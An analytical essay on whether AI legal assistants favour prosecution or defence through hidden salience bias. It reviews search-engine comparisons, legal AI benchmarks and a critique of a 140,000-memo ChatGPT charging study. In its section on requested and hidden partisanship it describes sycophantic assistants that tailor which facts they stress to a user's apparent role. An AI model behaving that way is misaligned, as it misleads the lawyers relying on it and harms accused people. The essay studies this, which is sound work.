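# Measuring whether AI legal assistants favor one side: hidden salience bias in adversarial legal work

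## What it means for a legal assistant to favor one side

An AI legal assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that helps lawyers find cases, summarize evidence and draft documents. Both sides of a criminal case can now use one. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) describes commercial products that help prosecutors draft charges. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets New Jersey's public defenders search their office's past briefs. Most concern about such programs is about their errors, but a program can also favor one side when everything it produces is accurate.

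In an invented case file, a New Jersey officer stops a car for a broken tail light, checks the license and writes a warning. The driver should be free to go, but the officer keeps asking questions for another twelve minutes and then asks to search the car. The driver agrees. The officer finds forty oxycodone pills under the seat, and the driver admits to owning them.

A prosecutor gives the police report to an assistant and asks for a memo on whether to charge. One memo might open with the twelve minutes. It explains that an officer's authority to hold a driver ends when the business of the traffic stop is done, that the report gives no reason to suspect anything more, and that a court may therefore exclude the pills. Another might open with the pills, the admission and the elements of unlawful possession, recommend a charge, and note in its last paragraph that the defense may challenge the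 length of the stop. Every sentence in both memos is true, and both cite the same cases. But a prosecutor with several hundred open files who reads only the first half-page will probably charge after reading the second memo and might well hold back after reading the first.

In an adversarial system, each party investigates, chooses its arguments and attacks the other's, and a judge or jury decides between them. The judge does not go looking for the twelve minutes. The maxim *audi alteram partem*, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes as a fundamental principle of natural justice, obliges the decision-maker to hear both sides, but this does little good if one side arrives without its best argument. Legal Futures reported an experiment in which AI advocates argued over evidence from real cases before AI judges. Across 20 systems, the stronger advocate won between 58% and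 71% of cases on average. Human judges may be harder to sway than AI judges. But most criminal cases never reach a judge's decision on guilt. In the United States, more than nine in ten convictions come from guilty pleas, and if nobody notices the search problem before the plea, no court is likely to rule on it.

### How an assistant produces a memo

A legal assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and that writes by continuing the text it is given. On its own, the model answers from memory. Legal products add a retrieval step before the model writes. When the prosecutor asks about the traffic stop, the software searches a database of statutes, opinions or briefs, picks out passages that seem relevant, and gives them to the model along with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in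 *Hallucination-Free?*, describe this as a move from a "closed-book" to an "open-book" setting.

The assistant can overlook the twelve minutes at either step. The search may match on "pills", "consent" and "vehicle" and return nothing about prolonged stops, or it may return the right passage and the model may give it little weight. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may have learned from far more text stating a general rule than text stating its exception, and may follow the general rule despite what the search returned. Here the general rule is that a search with consent is lawful, and the exception is consent that police obtain during an unlawful detention.

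After a model has learned from general text, developers shape its conduct by training it further on sample answers, on people's ratings of its own answers, and sometimes on written principles. Lawfare describes one such method, Constitutional AI, which the developer Anthropic introduced in late 2022 to train a model to follow a published list of rules. A model's trained values are the preferences and rules of conduct it acquires in training, especially in this later stage. They can affect a drug case even if nobody wrote a rule about drug cases. For example, a general caution about drugs could lead a model to argue for excluding the pills less forcefully than it argues for a charge.

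### Salience and salience bias

Salience is how prominently an assistant presents a fact, authority or argument. It includes whether the item appears at all, how early, at what length and with how much hedging. The search problem appears in the pills-first memo, but late and briefly.

Some selection among arguments is unavoidable. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) tested eight models on 28 debate questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, under six length conditions. It compared their answers with 243 arguments written by a professional debater and roughly balanced between the sides. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58.4% of the arguments, and coverage fell as the limit shrank. Every model gave more space to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments than to their opposites. On the social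 questions, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument did so to dismiss it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for those that opened with a libertarian one. Because the questions were political, the results don't support conclusions about legal tasks such as motions to suppress evidence, but they show that an answer can cover both sides, contain nothing false, and still lean in a way that researchers can measure.

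Salience bias is a systematic difference in how salient an assistant makes arguments of equal legal strength, depending on which side they help. A single memo that puts one side's argument first doesn't prove bias, because the same model might put the other side's first on the next attempt. Only a large number of files can reveal a bias. The arguments must be equally strong because an assistant should put a hopeless argument last.

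A model can also tend toward one outcome, such as recommending prosecution, whatever the facts or the user's role. This is its default leaning, which Pulvino and colleagues call a "default bias". A model's default leaning and its salience bias need not favor the same side. For example, an assistant might recommend dropping the pills case because the quantity is small, but still put the search problem last. The prosecutor would then have a lenient recommendation without knowing that the case had a legal defect.

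Asking the assistant whether it has been fair is a weak check. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarize texts at different lengths and checked which questions the summaries still answered. The models were consistent in what they kept, generally even across model families. But they could not report these priorities when asked, and the priorities matched human judgments of importance only weakly.

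### Faults that look similar

Invented citations are the best-known failure of legal AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that had documented 1,345 incidents by April 2026, involving 509 attorneys and 16 judges. An opponent who looks up a memo's citations can find the invented cases but not the omitted ones. Omission may also be the more current problem. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), earlier tools made citations up, while tools with a retrieval step tend to cite real documents, but incompletely or out of date. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in court work, treats omission as a separate risk from fabrication because output that contains nothing false can still mislead.

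Omissions alone do not make a tool biased. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and Ho (2026) tested two commercial products on surveys of statutes and found that Westlaw's was 58% accurate and LexisNexis's was 64% accurate. Some of the errors occurred because the retrieval step missed relevant provisions. If such misses affect both sides equally, the product performs poorly but does not favor either side.

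Testing for discrimination by race or sex requires a different comparison. Researchers change only the person's protected attributes in a case file and check whether the model's judgment changes, as *TriBench-Ko* does with judicial decisions. An assistant that gives the search problem little prominence for every driver, regardless of race or sex, passes this test. Pulvino and colleagues argue that favoring one side in this way may still widen racial disparities, because some groups are already overrepresented among the people affected.

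In tests that Magesh and colleagues ran on 2024 products, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of questions. A lawyer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but the reader of the pills-first memo gets no such warning.

### Requested and hidden partisanship

One-sided drafting is not a fault in itself. A defense lawyer who asks for a motion to exclude the pills does not want it to give the State's arguments equal weight. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) note in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* that reading the facts in favor of one's own side is a professional norm among advocates. A lawyer who requests a partisan draft knows which side it favors and can allow for that.

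Hidden partisanship can arise when a lawyer asks for an assessment and gets advocacy, such as a charging memo that looks balanced but effectively takes a side. It can also arise when a lawyer asks for advocacy and gets less of it than the opponent would. Suppose the same product writes three hedged paragraphs for the defense's motion and six confident pages for the State's opposition. Each lawyer got the partisan draft they asked for. The fault is the difference between the drafts, and neither lawyer can tell from their own draft that the product caused it.

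Pulvino and colleagues make a similar distinction for prosecutors' offices. A district attorney who campaigns on toughness and then prefers prosecution to diversion programs has a bias toward punishment, but the bias is open and voters can reverse it. They object to biases that are hidden, unintended or at odds with stated policy.

Prosecutors and defense attorneys also have different duties. Cho and colleagues cite Swiss law, which requires prosecutors to consider evidence that helps the accused as well as evidence that incriminates, and requires defense attorneys to emphasize whatever helps their client. A prosecutor with that duty has good reason to want the search-first memo. A sycophantic assistant, one that tells users what they seem to want to hear, may instead treat the prosecutor as someone who wants a conviction and supply the case for one, even though the prosecutor's job includes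 looking for weak points in that case. Cho and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from the behavior they study, in which a model selects facts as a strategist for the user's role would. This can happen even when the user has expressed no opinion.

Even a careful lawyer might miss the buried paragraph because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary information. Among the research that Pulvino and colleagues review, studies of radiologists come closest to the traffic stop. When detection software missed an abnormality, doctors became more likely to miss it too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a project with judges among its contributors, identifies the worst harm in tasks that users would have completed correctly on their own. A prosecutor who would have spotted the twelve minutes in the police report, but reads the memo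 instead, is in that position.

Slanted help may also change what the writer thinks. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The attitudes of those who used an assistant with biased autocomplete suggestions moved toward the AI's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realize this is happening. Lawyers reviewing a file may be more on their guard than these participants, who were giving opinions on public questions.

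### Where a tilt could come from

An assistant could come to favor one side in four ways. The search index and its ranking determine which authorities reach the model, and different engines return different results for the same query. The model may learn the prosecution's way of presenting a case from its training text, since police reports, press releases and the news stories based on them appear to outnumber public writing by the defense. The values it is trained on may lead it to develop some arguments more readily than others. The model may also adapt what it selects to the user's apparent role without being instructed to, an effect that Cho and colleagues call "stakeholder drift bias".

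The evidence is uneven, and little of it compares the two sides directly. Stammbach and colleagues tested eight retrieval models on 170 real queries from New Jersey defenders. The best model placed only about 37% of the relevant passages in its top five results, and further training on existing legal search datasets made performance worse. Defenders evidently search in ways those datasets don't reflect. The study tested no prosecutors' queries, so it is unknown whether prosecutors fare any better.

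Pulvino and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the imbalance of text, though they don't count documents. They argue that charging papers assert guilt in set phrases, defense lawyers tend to avoid publicity, and guilty pleas leave a record dominated by the prosecutor's version. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared eight families of open models before and after the later stage of training and found that this stage changed how prominently different climate solutions featured in their answers. Trained values could therefore affect legal work too, but climate policy is too different from criminal procedure for the study to establish that they do.

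### Why a 50/50 split is the wrong standard

A memo can give each side equal space and still favor one of them, because criminal law places different burdens on the two sides. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and on some questions a presumption applies before anyone has argued anything. Stammbach and colleagues reprint a New Jersey defense brief about an unlawfully prolonged stop, which quotes the rule that warrantless stops and searches are presumptively invalid and that the State bears the burden of justifying them. So if the police report gives no reason for the extra twelve minutes of the stop, that omission counts against the State. A memo that fills half its space with reasons the officer might have had gets the burden wrong.

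The merits are also uneven, and they can favor either side. The State has to establish every element of the offense, while the defense may need only one good point. A memo with four paragraphs on possession and one on the stop could be fair, provided that the paragraph on the stop comes first and makes clear that the issue could end the case. If the file instead showed that the officer saw the pills on the passenger seat two minutes into the stop, the argument for excluding them would be weak, and an assistant that still gave it half the memo would be favoring the defense.

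The definition of salience bias refers to equal legal strength, which is hard to judge. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan could use a roughly balanced list of political arguments as their baseline, and they say explicitly that they measure emphasis, not soundness. A legal test needs someone to judge soundness, and trained people disagree. Even on the simpler question of whether a passage was relevant to a defender's query, Stammbach and colleagues and an independent annotator with law school experience reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any measure of the gap between the help each side gets therefore depends on how well someone has first matched the arguments for strength.

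## Six legal search engines given the same queries

In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart (2017) compared the cases that six legal search engines returned for the same queries and found that they mostly differed. This comparison didn't require the slow work of matching arguments for strength. The data date from 2015, before language models wrote legal memos, but today's assistants still begin with a search.

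### Fifty searches, ten results each

Search engines are usually hard to compare because they cover different material. Legal databases, however, hold largely the same published court decisions. Mart limited each search to the reported (officially published) decisions of one federal court or group of courts, so all six engines searched nearly the same set. Their coverage starts in different years, but all six had every reported federal case since 1933, and only two of the study's 3,000 results were older.

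The engines were Westlaw and Lexis Advance, the two oldest and most expensive, along with Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. Mart wrote 50 keyword searches of several words, each with at least one legal phrase or concept. One was *administrative search 4th amendment warrant requirement*, limited to decisions from the Southern District of New York. Mart describes the searches as "medium-good", the sort a lawyer might start with and then refine. She left out quotation marks because they would have changed how Westlaw handled the search.

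Every search had to return at least ten cases in all six databases. To ensure this, Mart changed the court 15 times, revised three searches and replaced two. The sample therefore leans toward well-litigated questions, which she acknowledges may introduce its own bias. She examined only the top ten results because people who search online rarely read further.

Five research assistants each judged the relevance of the cases returned by ten searches. They were given a short statement of the legal problem behind each search, and counted a case as relevant if it could help with that problem in any way, even by analogy. To check consistency, all five also judged the same five searches. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, which is interpreted much like Cohen's kappa.

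### How little the lists overlapped

On average, four of the ten cases in each list appeared in no other list. Another 25% of cases appeared in two lists, 15% in three and 9.5% in four. Between Lexis and Westlaw, the two market leaders, 72% of the cases appeared in only one of the two lists, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab.

No more than about 7% of the cases appeared in all six engines' results, but accounts differ on the exact share. Mart gives it as about 7% in her introduction. In her results section, she writes that slightly less than 7% were "in five databases and in six databases", which could be a combined figure or a figure for each group. The legal news site Above the Law reported just under 7% for each. Neither reading fits exactly, because the other shares add up to 89.5%, which leaves 10.5% for the two groups together.

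Many of the results were also irrelevant:

| Database | Relevant cases in top ten | Relevant cases in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% |
| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% |

These figures qualify the finding about overlap. When more than half of a list is irrelevant, some of its unique cases will be irrelevant too, but not all of them. Westlaw had the largest share of cases that were both unique and relevant, at 33%, compared with 20% for Lexis Advance, so a lawyer who used only one of the two would have missed useful cases. Mart also points out that counting relevant cases can mislead, because a list with only the two leading decisions may be more useful than a list with eight minor ones. Her assistants lacked the specialist knowledge to tell leading decisions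 from minor ones.

The results also changed over time. Mart searched four of the databases for *right to receive information* in 2013 and again in 2016. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order. Seven of Lexis Advance's ten were new to the list, although all seven had been in the database in 2013. All ten of Fastcase's had changed, and only two of the new ones were decided after the first search. Any comparison of these engines therefore describes them at one point in time. *Results may vary in legal research databases*, Mart's 2018 article in the ABA Journal, carries a note that all six providers had changed their algorithms since the study.

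### The design choices behind the differences

Engineers have to make many small decisions before a search engine can rank results. Suppose the defense lawyer in the oxycodone case searches for *consent search prolonged traffic stop*.

Stemming reduces a word to its root, so that "prolonged" matches "prolonging". Some engines also add synonyms. Without them, a search for "prolonged" may miss an opinion that refers to an "extended" stop. Mart reports that Google Scholar did not search for synonyms. Phrase recognition determines whether the engine treats "traffic stop" as a single legal concept or as two common words. Proximity, a related setting, controls how much weight the engine gives to search terms appearing close together.

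Dropped terms may matter most here. Fastcase's natural-language search could return cases that lacked some of the query's terms. If an engine accepts documents that contain only four of the five words, the lawyer could get ten real cases about ordinary consent searches in which nobody prolonged anything, so the results would not address the twelve minutes.

Engines then rank their results. Ravel, Casetext and Google Scholar ranked cases partly by how often later documents had cited them. This helps established decisions and may hurt a recent one that narrows police authority, since few courts have had time to cite it. Google Scholar returned the highest share of older cases in the study. Westlaw also used records of which documents its customers had opened, and Lexis Advance boosted cases by an "activity score". If most of the customers who research traffic stops work for one side, their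 habits could affect what the other side sees, though Mart did not test for this.

Even the order of steps can change the results. For one search in Westlaw, choosing the court first returned 2,920 cases, while searching first and then filtering by court returned four. Mart compares these choices to an experiment in which three groups of programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. Given the same record of one car's driving, their programs issued from zero to 661 tickets.

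### Divergence without direction

Mart's study shows that the engines returned very different results for the same query and that design choices matter. It doesn't show that any engine favored prosecutors, defendants or anyone else, because nobody labeled the cases by the side they helped. For the administrative-search query, the assistants were instructed to look for cases on "whether or not" a search requires a warrant, so a decision upholding a warrantless search counted the same as a decision condemning one.

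An invented example shows why the labels are needed. Suppose a database holds 40 strong, relevant decisions on prolonged traffic stops. The court excluded the evidence in 20, which helps the defense, and admitted it in the other 20, which helps the prosecution. Four engines, A to D, each return ten of these cases. An engine's side gap is the share of the defense-favoring cases it returns minus the share of the equally strong prosecution-favoring cases it returns.

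| Engines | Cases in both lists | Defense cases in each list | Prosecution cases in each list | Side gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 25% − 25% = 0 |
| C and D | 9 of 10 | 2 | 8 | 10% − 40% = −30 points |

Search engines A and B return almost entirely different results, but neither favors a side. C and D return similar results, but both rank the defense's cases low. A study that measured only overlap would raise concerns about A and B and miss the bias in C and D.

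Mart and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab both give the usual advice to search more than one database. A lawyer who searches B after A gains eight new cases, but a defense lawyer who searches D after C gains only one, and it helps the prosecution. If the opponent also uses C or D, both sides may miss the same argument.

The side gap also depends on how the relevant decisions split between the two sides. If courts had admitted the evidence in 32 of the 40 decisions and excluded it in eight, the same list of eight prosecution cases and two defense cases would include a quarter of each group. The side gap would then be zero, and the list would reflect the case law.

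Mart comes closest to addressing whether the engines favor one side when she discusses classification. Westlaw and Lexis Advance sort cases under headings that reflect a nineteenth-century view of how law is organized, and she cites complaints that such systems have hindered research in newer fields such as civil rights. A scheme with no good heading for a new kind of claim could hurt whoever brings it, but Mart did not measure this. Her appendix includes a class exercise in which students represent a worker who alleges a racially motivated firing and must find "a good case for your client" in the top ten results. Judging every result this way for each party would have shown which side the results favored. This may still be possible because Mart posted the searches and data online, but the findings would describe the engines as they worked in 2015.

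### Mart's case for disclosure

Mart argues that database companies owe their users "algorithmic accountability", by which she means disclosure of how a system prioritizes, classifies, associates and filters documents, mainly because users are unlikely to notice a problem themselves. When an Amazon technician changed one tag in 2009, 57,000 books disappeared from search results, including many with gay and lesbian themes. Their authors noticed, but a lawyer who never sees a case has no comparable warning. Mart adds that lawyers who know what an engine favors can adjust for it, which she connects with their duty to do competent research.

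The companies say their algorithms are trade secrets. Mart replies that they can describe what a ranking favors without publishing the code, and some already had. Fastcase let users see the factors in its ranking and change their weights, and LexisNexis explained its search to her when she asked. But companies have disclosed little more. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab could list several factors for Westlaw and Lexis, and knew that Fastcase used 16, but it found no account of how much each factor counted. Niedringhaus (2026), in *Can your AI Think Like a Lawyer*, writes that trade-secret protection still leaves users of AI models "mostly clueless" about what a model prioritizes.

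Mart's argument is persuasive but limited. A list of ranking factors would let a lawyer guess that a recent case might rank low, and it would reveal little to competitors, but it wouldn't show whether a search engine favors one side. "Number of citations" sounds neutral, yet whether it helps the prosecution depends on which decisions judges have cited. To find that out, someone has to label the search results by side, which they can do with ordinary access to the product, without knowing its secrets.

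### From lists of cases to written answers

The six engines now have fewer owners. LexisNexis bought Ravel in June 2017. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, bought Casetext in 2023. Fastcase merged with another research company, vLex, that same year, and the legal software company Clio later acquired vLex. Ed Walters, who ran Fastcase at the time of Mart's study, spoke for vLex in Artificial Lawyer's *vLex Does Well At ‘AI Smackdown’ + Ed Walters Interview* (2025). Only Google Scholar remains outside these three groups. Lawyers therefore have fewer independent places to check a result, though products with the same owner may still rank cases differently.

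The products have also changed. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* describes assistants that plan and carry out research in these databases. CoCounsel Legal works on Westlaw, and Clio's Vincent works on the collection that came from vLex. A lawyer may read the assistant's written answer instead of opening ten cases, and so depends on how the assistant describes those cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The assistant might answer that some courts do and cite a case that doesn't say so.

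AI legal research tools still give different answers to the same question. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes a test in which three law librarians put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI. One question was whether employees can sue under a new California law on leave after a reproductive loss. Lexis and Westlaw found no explicit right to sue. Vincent found a regulation that the others had missed and concluded that there was such a right. The two answers favor opposite sides, with Vincent's helping employees and the other helping employers.

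Another question concerned appeals over class certification, the court's permission to sue on behalf of a group. In California, a party who is refused certification must appeal immediately under the "death knell" doctrine. All three tools gave the correct standard for the appeal. Lexis left out the warning about the deadline, Westlaw put it in a list where the librarian thought a reader might not notice it, and Vincent put it in a section on exceptions. These differences in salience matter mainly to plaintiffs, who lose the appeal if they miss the deadline. But three questions are too few to establish a bias, and one of the librarians, Mark Gediman, noted that the same system answers a little differently each time.

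Larger tests have mostly scored accuracy. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found LexisNexis's assistant accurate on 65% of questions and Westlaw's on 42%. This reverses Mart's order, but they graded written answers rather than lists of cases. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI* (2026) cautions that the versions they tested now appear out of date, and reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

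The testing company Vals AI compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 research questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four tools were between 79% and 81% accurate, and the lawyers averaged 71%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication. Vals AI's *VLAIR* scored accuracy, the authority of the sources and whether the answer was fit to share with a client. Tools with nearly equal scores on those criteria could cite different cases or all omit the same ones. The State Bar of Nevada's *Vincent AI Review* gave Vincent 2.5 out of 5 for bias and fairness, partly because the reviewers saw no comprehensive policy on the subject, which is not evidence that its answers were slanted.

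The survey of unemployment insurance law by Afane and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell from a tool's errors which side it favors. The survey used 1,647 questions about whether a given state has a given rule. Westlaw's tool tended to answer yes. It found 91% of the rules that existed but also reported 596 that, according to the answer key, did not. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the existing rules. On a set of 24 questions, half of the Lexis tool's answers changed depending on whether the researchers asked about all states at once or three at a time.

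A tool that tends to answer yes does not consistently favor workers or the state, because whom a yes helps depends on the question. Westlaw's tool incorrectly answered yes when asked whether a state runs a program that lets unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits, an error that gives workers false hope. It also incorrectly answered yes when asked whether the state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments, which credits the state with a power it lacks. To check whether a tool's errors favor one side, someone would have to sort the questions by whom a yes helps and compare the error rates.

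The answer key had gaps too. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled it over six months. Afane and colleagues checked the 181 apparent false alarms from a third tool, their own research system, and found that 135 were real provisions the attorneys had missed. The largest share of these concerned grounds for excusing people from repaying benefits they should not have received. Grading against the uncorrected key would have penalized a tool for finding rules that help workers.

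## 140,000 charging memos drafted from police reports

A charging memo recommends whether to go ahead with a case, so we can tell which side it helps without labeling it first, as we must with search results. Pulvino and colleagues had ChatGPT draft more than 140,000 memos from real police reports and score how strongly each case pointed toward charges. They were looking for racial bias and found almost none, but the average scores favored prosecution in nearly every condition, even when the user was a defense attorney.

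Pulvino and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already several generations old when they published the study in January 2026. The results therefore apply to a past product, but the study's design and weaknesses still matter to anyone who wants to run the same test on a current model.

### Twenty reports in two versions

The reports came from police in Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City and covered shoplifting, petty larceny, drug possession and possession with intent to sell. The researchers kept only reports that included an arrest, then drew 20 at random. One was about a high school student with a marijuana vape.

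For each report they also wrote an altered copy containing a legal flaw, choosing the most serious one that the story could plausibly bear:

- Eight copies had a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency or procedural error.
- Four had a moderate flaw, a problem with the evidence that made prosecution harder but not impossible.
- Eight had a severe flaw, an evidentiary or constitutional defect that undermined the case.

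The twelve extra minutes in the oxycodone case would probably count as severe, because the State would have little evidence left if a court excluded the pills.

The researchers then gave the model each version under 30 different names, 15 typical of Black men and 15 typical of White men, with race and gender also stated. They used four prompts and ran every combination 30 times. For 20 reports in two versions each, that would make 144,000 requests, but the total was slightly lower because two names came up twice.

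The short prosecutor prompt called for a memo to a supervisor on whether to file charges or dismiss. The long one specified the memo's sections, mentioned caseloads and limited resources, and gave diversion as the alternative to charges. Diversion sends a suspect to a program such as treatment or counseling instead of prosecution. The two defense prompts, also one short and one long, called for a memo on what the prosecutor was likely to do. Most memos from the short prompts were one to three sentences long.

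The model also had to give a score with each memo. On the long prompts, the scale ran from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an evenly balanced case and higher scores meant the case leaned toward charges.

### What moved the scores

Pulvino and colleagues averaged the 30 runs of each combination and ran a regression on the averages, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the score when the others stay the same. The regression compared each report only with other versions of the same report, so that the strength of a case could not be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. It also let the effect of a flaw differ between prompts.

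The predicted score is 73.9 for the baseline case, an unaltered report about a Black suspect submitted with the long defense prompt. Switching to the long prosecutor prompt raises the score by 6.6 points, and switching to the short defense prompt raises it by 10.7. A minor flaw lowers it by 4.0 points, a moderate flaw by 5.8 and a severe flaw by 35.2. The score is 0.5 points higher for a White suspect, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

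These effects do not simply add up, because the regression has further terms for combinations. For example, a severe flaw costs 35.2 points under the long defense prompt, but the short defense prompt gives 20.2 of them back. The predicted score for a severe flaw under the short defense prompt is therefore 73.9 + 10.7 − 35.2 + 20.2, or about 70. The same arithmetic gives all 16 predictions:

| Prompt | No added flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
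|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, defense | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |
| Long, prosecutor | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Short, defense | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Short, prosecutor | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |

Only two predictions fall below 50, both for severe flaws under long prompts. A defense attorney asking about a badly flawed case would, on average, have read that charges were likely if they typed the short prompt and unlikely if they typed the long one.

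The user's role had no consistent effect. When the flaw was severe, the prosecutor prompt scored ten points higher than the defense prompt in the long version but nine points lower in the short version.

Pulvino and colleagues conclude that the model recommends prosecution even when it is "presented with clear constitutional violations". The predictions support this for the short prompts. For the long prompts, the average recommendation changed when the flaw was severe, though only barely for prosecutors. The small drops for lesser flaws are also hard to call mistakes, because the researchers defined those flaws as leaving a case that could go forward.

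### How far to trust the levels

The differences between scores in the table are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the regression gives each report its own adjustment and the constant of 73.9 depends on how the researchers coded those adjustments. The constant could describe the average report or a single reference report. The article's three regressions suggest a single report. If their constants described the average report, all three would imply the same overall mean score, but the simplest implies about 80 and the fullest about 75. The three regressions agree if the reference report's altered copy had a moderate flaw.

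The average report could therefore score several points higher or lower than the table shows, which matters for a prediction of 49. Pulvino and colleagues describe the short prosecutor prompt's score for a severe flaw as "hovering near the filing threshold", which suggests the average report scored somewhat below the table's 60.

The short prompts raise a different problem. Prosecutors' scores ran from 0 to 10 and defense attorneys' from 1 to 10, but the analysis puts every score on a scale of 100, and the article doesn't explain the conversion. Multiplying by ten is the obvious method, but it would turn the midpoint of the defense scale into 55 instead of 50.

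The wording of the short scale was also ambiguous. It described the score as the "certainty of our recommendation" but also said that 1 meant certain dismissal and 10 meant certain filing. A model that followed only the first part might score a confident recommendation to dismiss as a 9. Such mistakes would raise scores most where dismissal was the right answer, which is where the short prompts look worst. The 10.7 points for a short prompt may therefore reflect the scale's wording as well as the missing context.

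The published margins of error are also too narrow for general claims about police reports. The calculation treats 4,784 averages as independent observations, but only eight reports had a severe flaw, and putting 30 names on the same report reveals little about how the model would handle another severely flawed report.

### What the memos put first

The scores measure default leaning, so assessing salience requires reading the memos. In one police report, officers stopped a person only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched the person and found a gram or two of crack cocaine. ChatGPT's memo did not flag the search. It cited the seriousness of the offense and the public interest in prosecuting drug crimes. In another report, officers gave no reason for a traffic stop, impounded the car and found white powder in it. Some memos missed the problem with that search too.

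Memos for the defense had similar gaps. One predicted prosecution in a drug case while acknowledging that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. Another omitted the police report's statement that the suspects had paid for the goods, and listed their concealment of the goods as a weakness for the defense.

The model did better when the police had arrested the wrong people, and recommended dismissal. A reader can spot a misidentification from the report alone, but has to know the rule on traffic stops to notice that one went on too long. The severe flaws included both kinds, and the published averages do not separate them, so the results can't show how often the model would have missed the twelve minutes.

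Besides giving examples, Pulvino and colleagues searched the memos for keywords. They counted a memo as raising a legal issue if it contained any of ten terms, including "misidentified", "unconstitutional", "footage", "accused" and "weak". The list does not include "suppress", "Fourth Amendment" or "unlawful search". The search would therefore miss a warning that a court might suppress the pills because the stop ran too long, but it would count a sentence saying that store footage shows the accused taking a jacket.

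This matters for the study's finding that when a memo noted a legal issue, the average score was 45, but the model still recommended prosecution 36% of the time. Pulvino and colleagues read this as a sign that the model treated constitutional defects as one consideration among many, when they should have come first. The flyer memo does suggest such a problem, but if the finding is based on the same keywords, some of those memos may have mentioned footage and no defect.

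The other word lists have similar faults. "Diversion" and "program" counted as language of rehabilitation, but both words appeared in the long prompts, so a memo could repeat them only to reject a diversion program and still count. "Security" and "order" counted as references to public safety, so a mention of a store's security guard could count too. More than 40% of the long prosecutor memos and 20% of the long defense memos contained a public-safety term. Pulvino and colleagues think these rates are high for minor offenses by people with no stated criminal record. They may be right, but the word count is too crude to settle it.

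### A forecast is not a defense

With the defense prompts, the model predicted what the prosecutor would do instead of recommending what to do, as it did for prosecutors. That is narrower than helping the accused. Pulvino and colleagues chose this wording so that they could compare the two sets of scores, but it changed the task along with the role. On a defense prompt, a score of 70 for a badly flawed case might mean that the model missed the flaw, or that it predicted a prosecutor would file charges regardless, which could be an accurate and useful warning.

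The long defense prompt did call for the strengths and weaknesses of the case, so the model had some room to present the client's side. None of the prompts called for a motion to exclude evidence or a letter urging dismissal. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would argue less forcefully for the defense than for the State.

The study also lacks a human baseline. The marijuana vape case averaged 68.5, and a case about $13 of shoplifted goods averaged 70.9. Pulvino and colleagues object that many prosecutors' offices now divert or decline cases like these. Other offices still charge them, and the study has no record of what experienced prosecutors would have done with these 20 reports, so a high score could reflect either the model's leaning or ordinary practice.

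In *Charging "Handoffs" Between Police and Prosecutors* (2026), Shima Baradaran Baughman and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 414 case files from one US county in 2019. For each of 1,340 charges, the data link the offense police recommended, the offense the prosecutor filed and the final outcome. Giving a model the police reports from such files would show whether it favors charges more often than prosecutors do, but not who was right, since prosecutors may charge too readily.

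The altered reports partly make up for the missing baseline. The proper score for a drug case is unknown, but it should fall sharply when the only evidence comes from an unlawful search. Comparing scores before and after the alteration is the strongest part of the design, and it gives better evidence of a fault than the high scores for unaltered reports do.

### The imbalance of legal text

Pulvino and colleagues attribute the model's leaning mainly to its training text, where charging documents, police accounts and guilty pleas make the prosecution's version dominant. A typical charging document asserts that a defendant "did unlawfully, willfully, knowingly, and corruptly" commit a crime.

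Cases that prosecutors drop or divert tend to leave fewer documents. So a model that learned accurately from every public record could still overestimate how often an arrest leads to a conviction.

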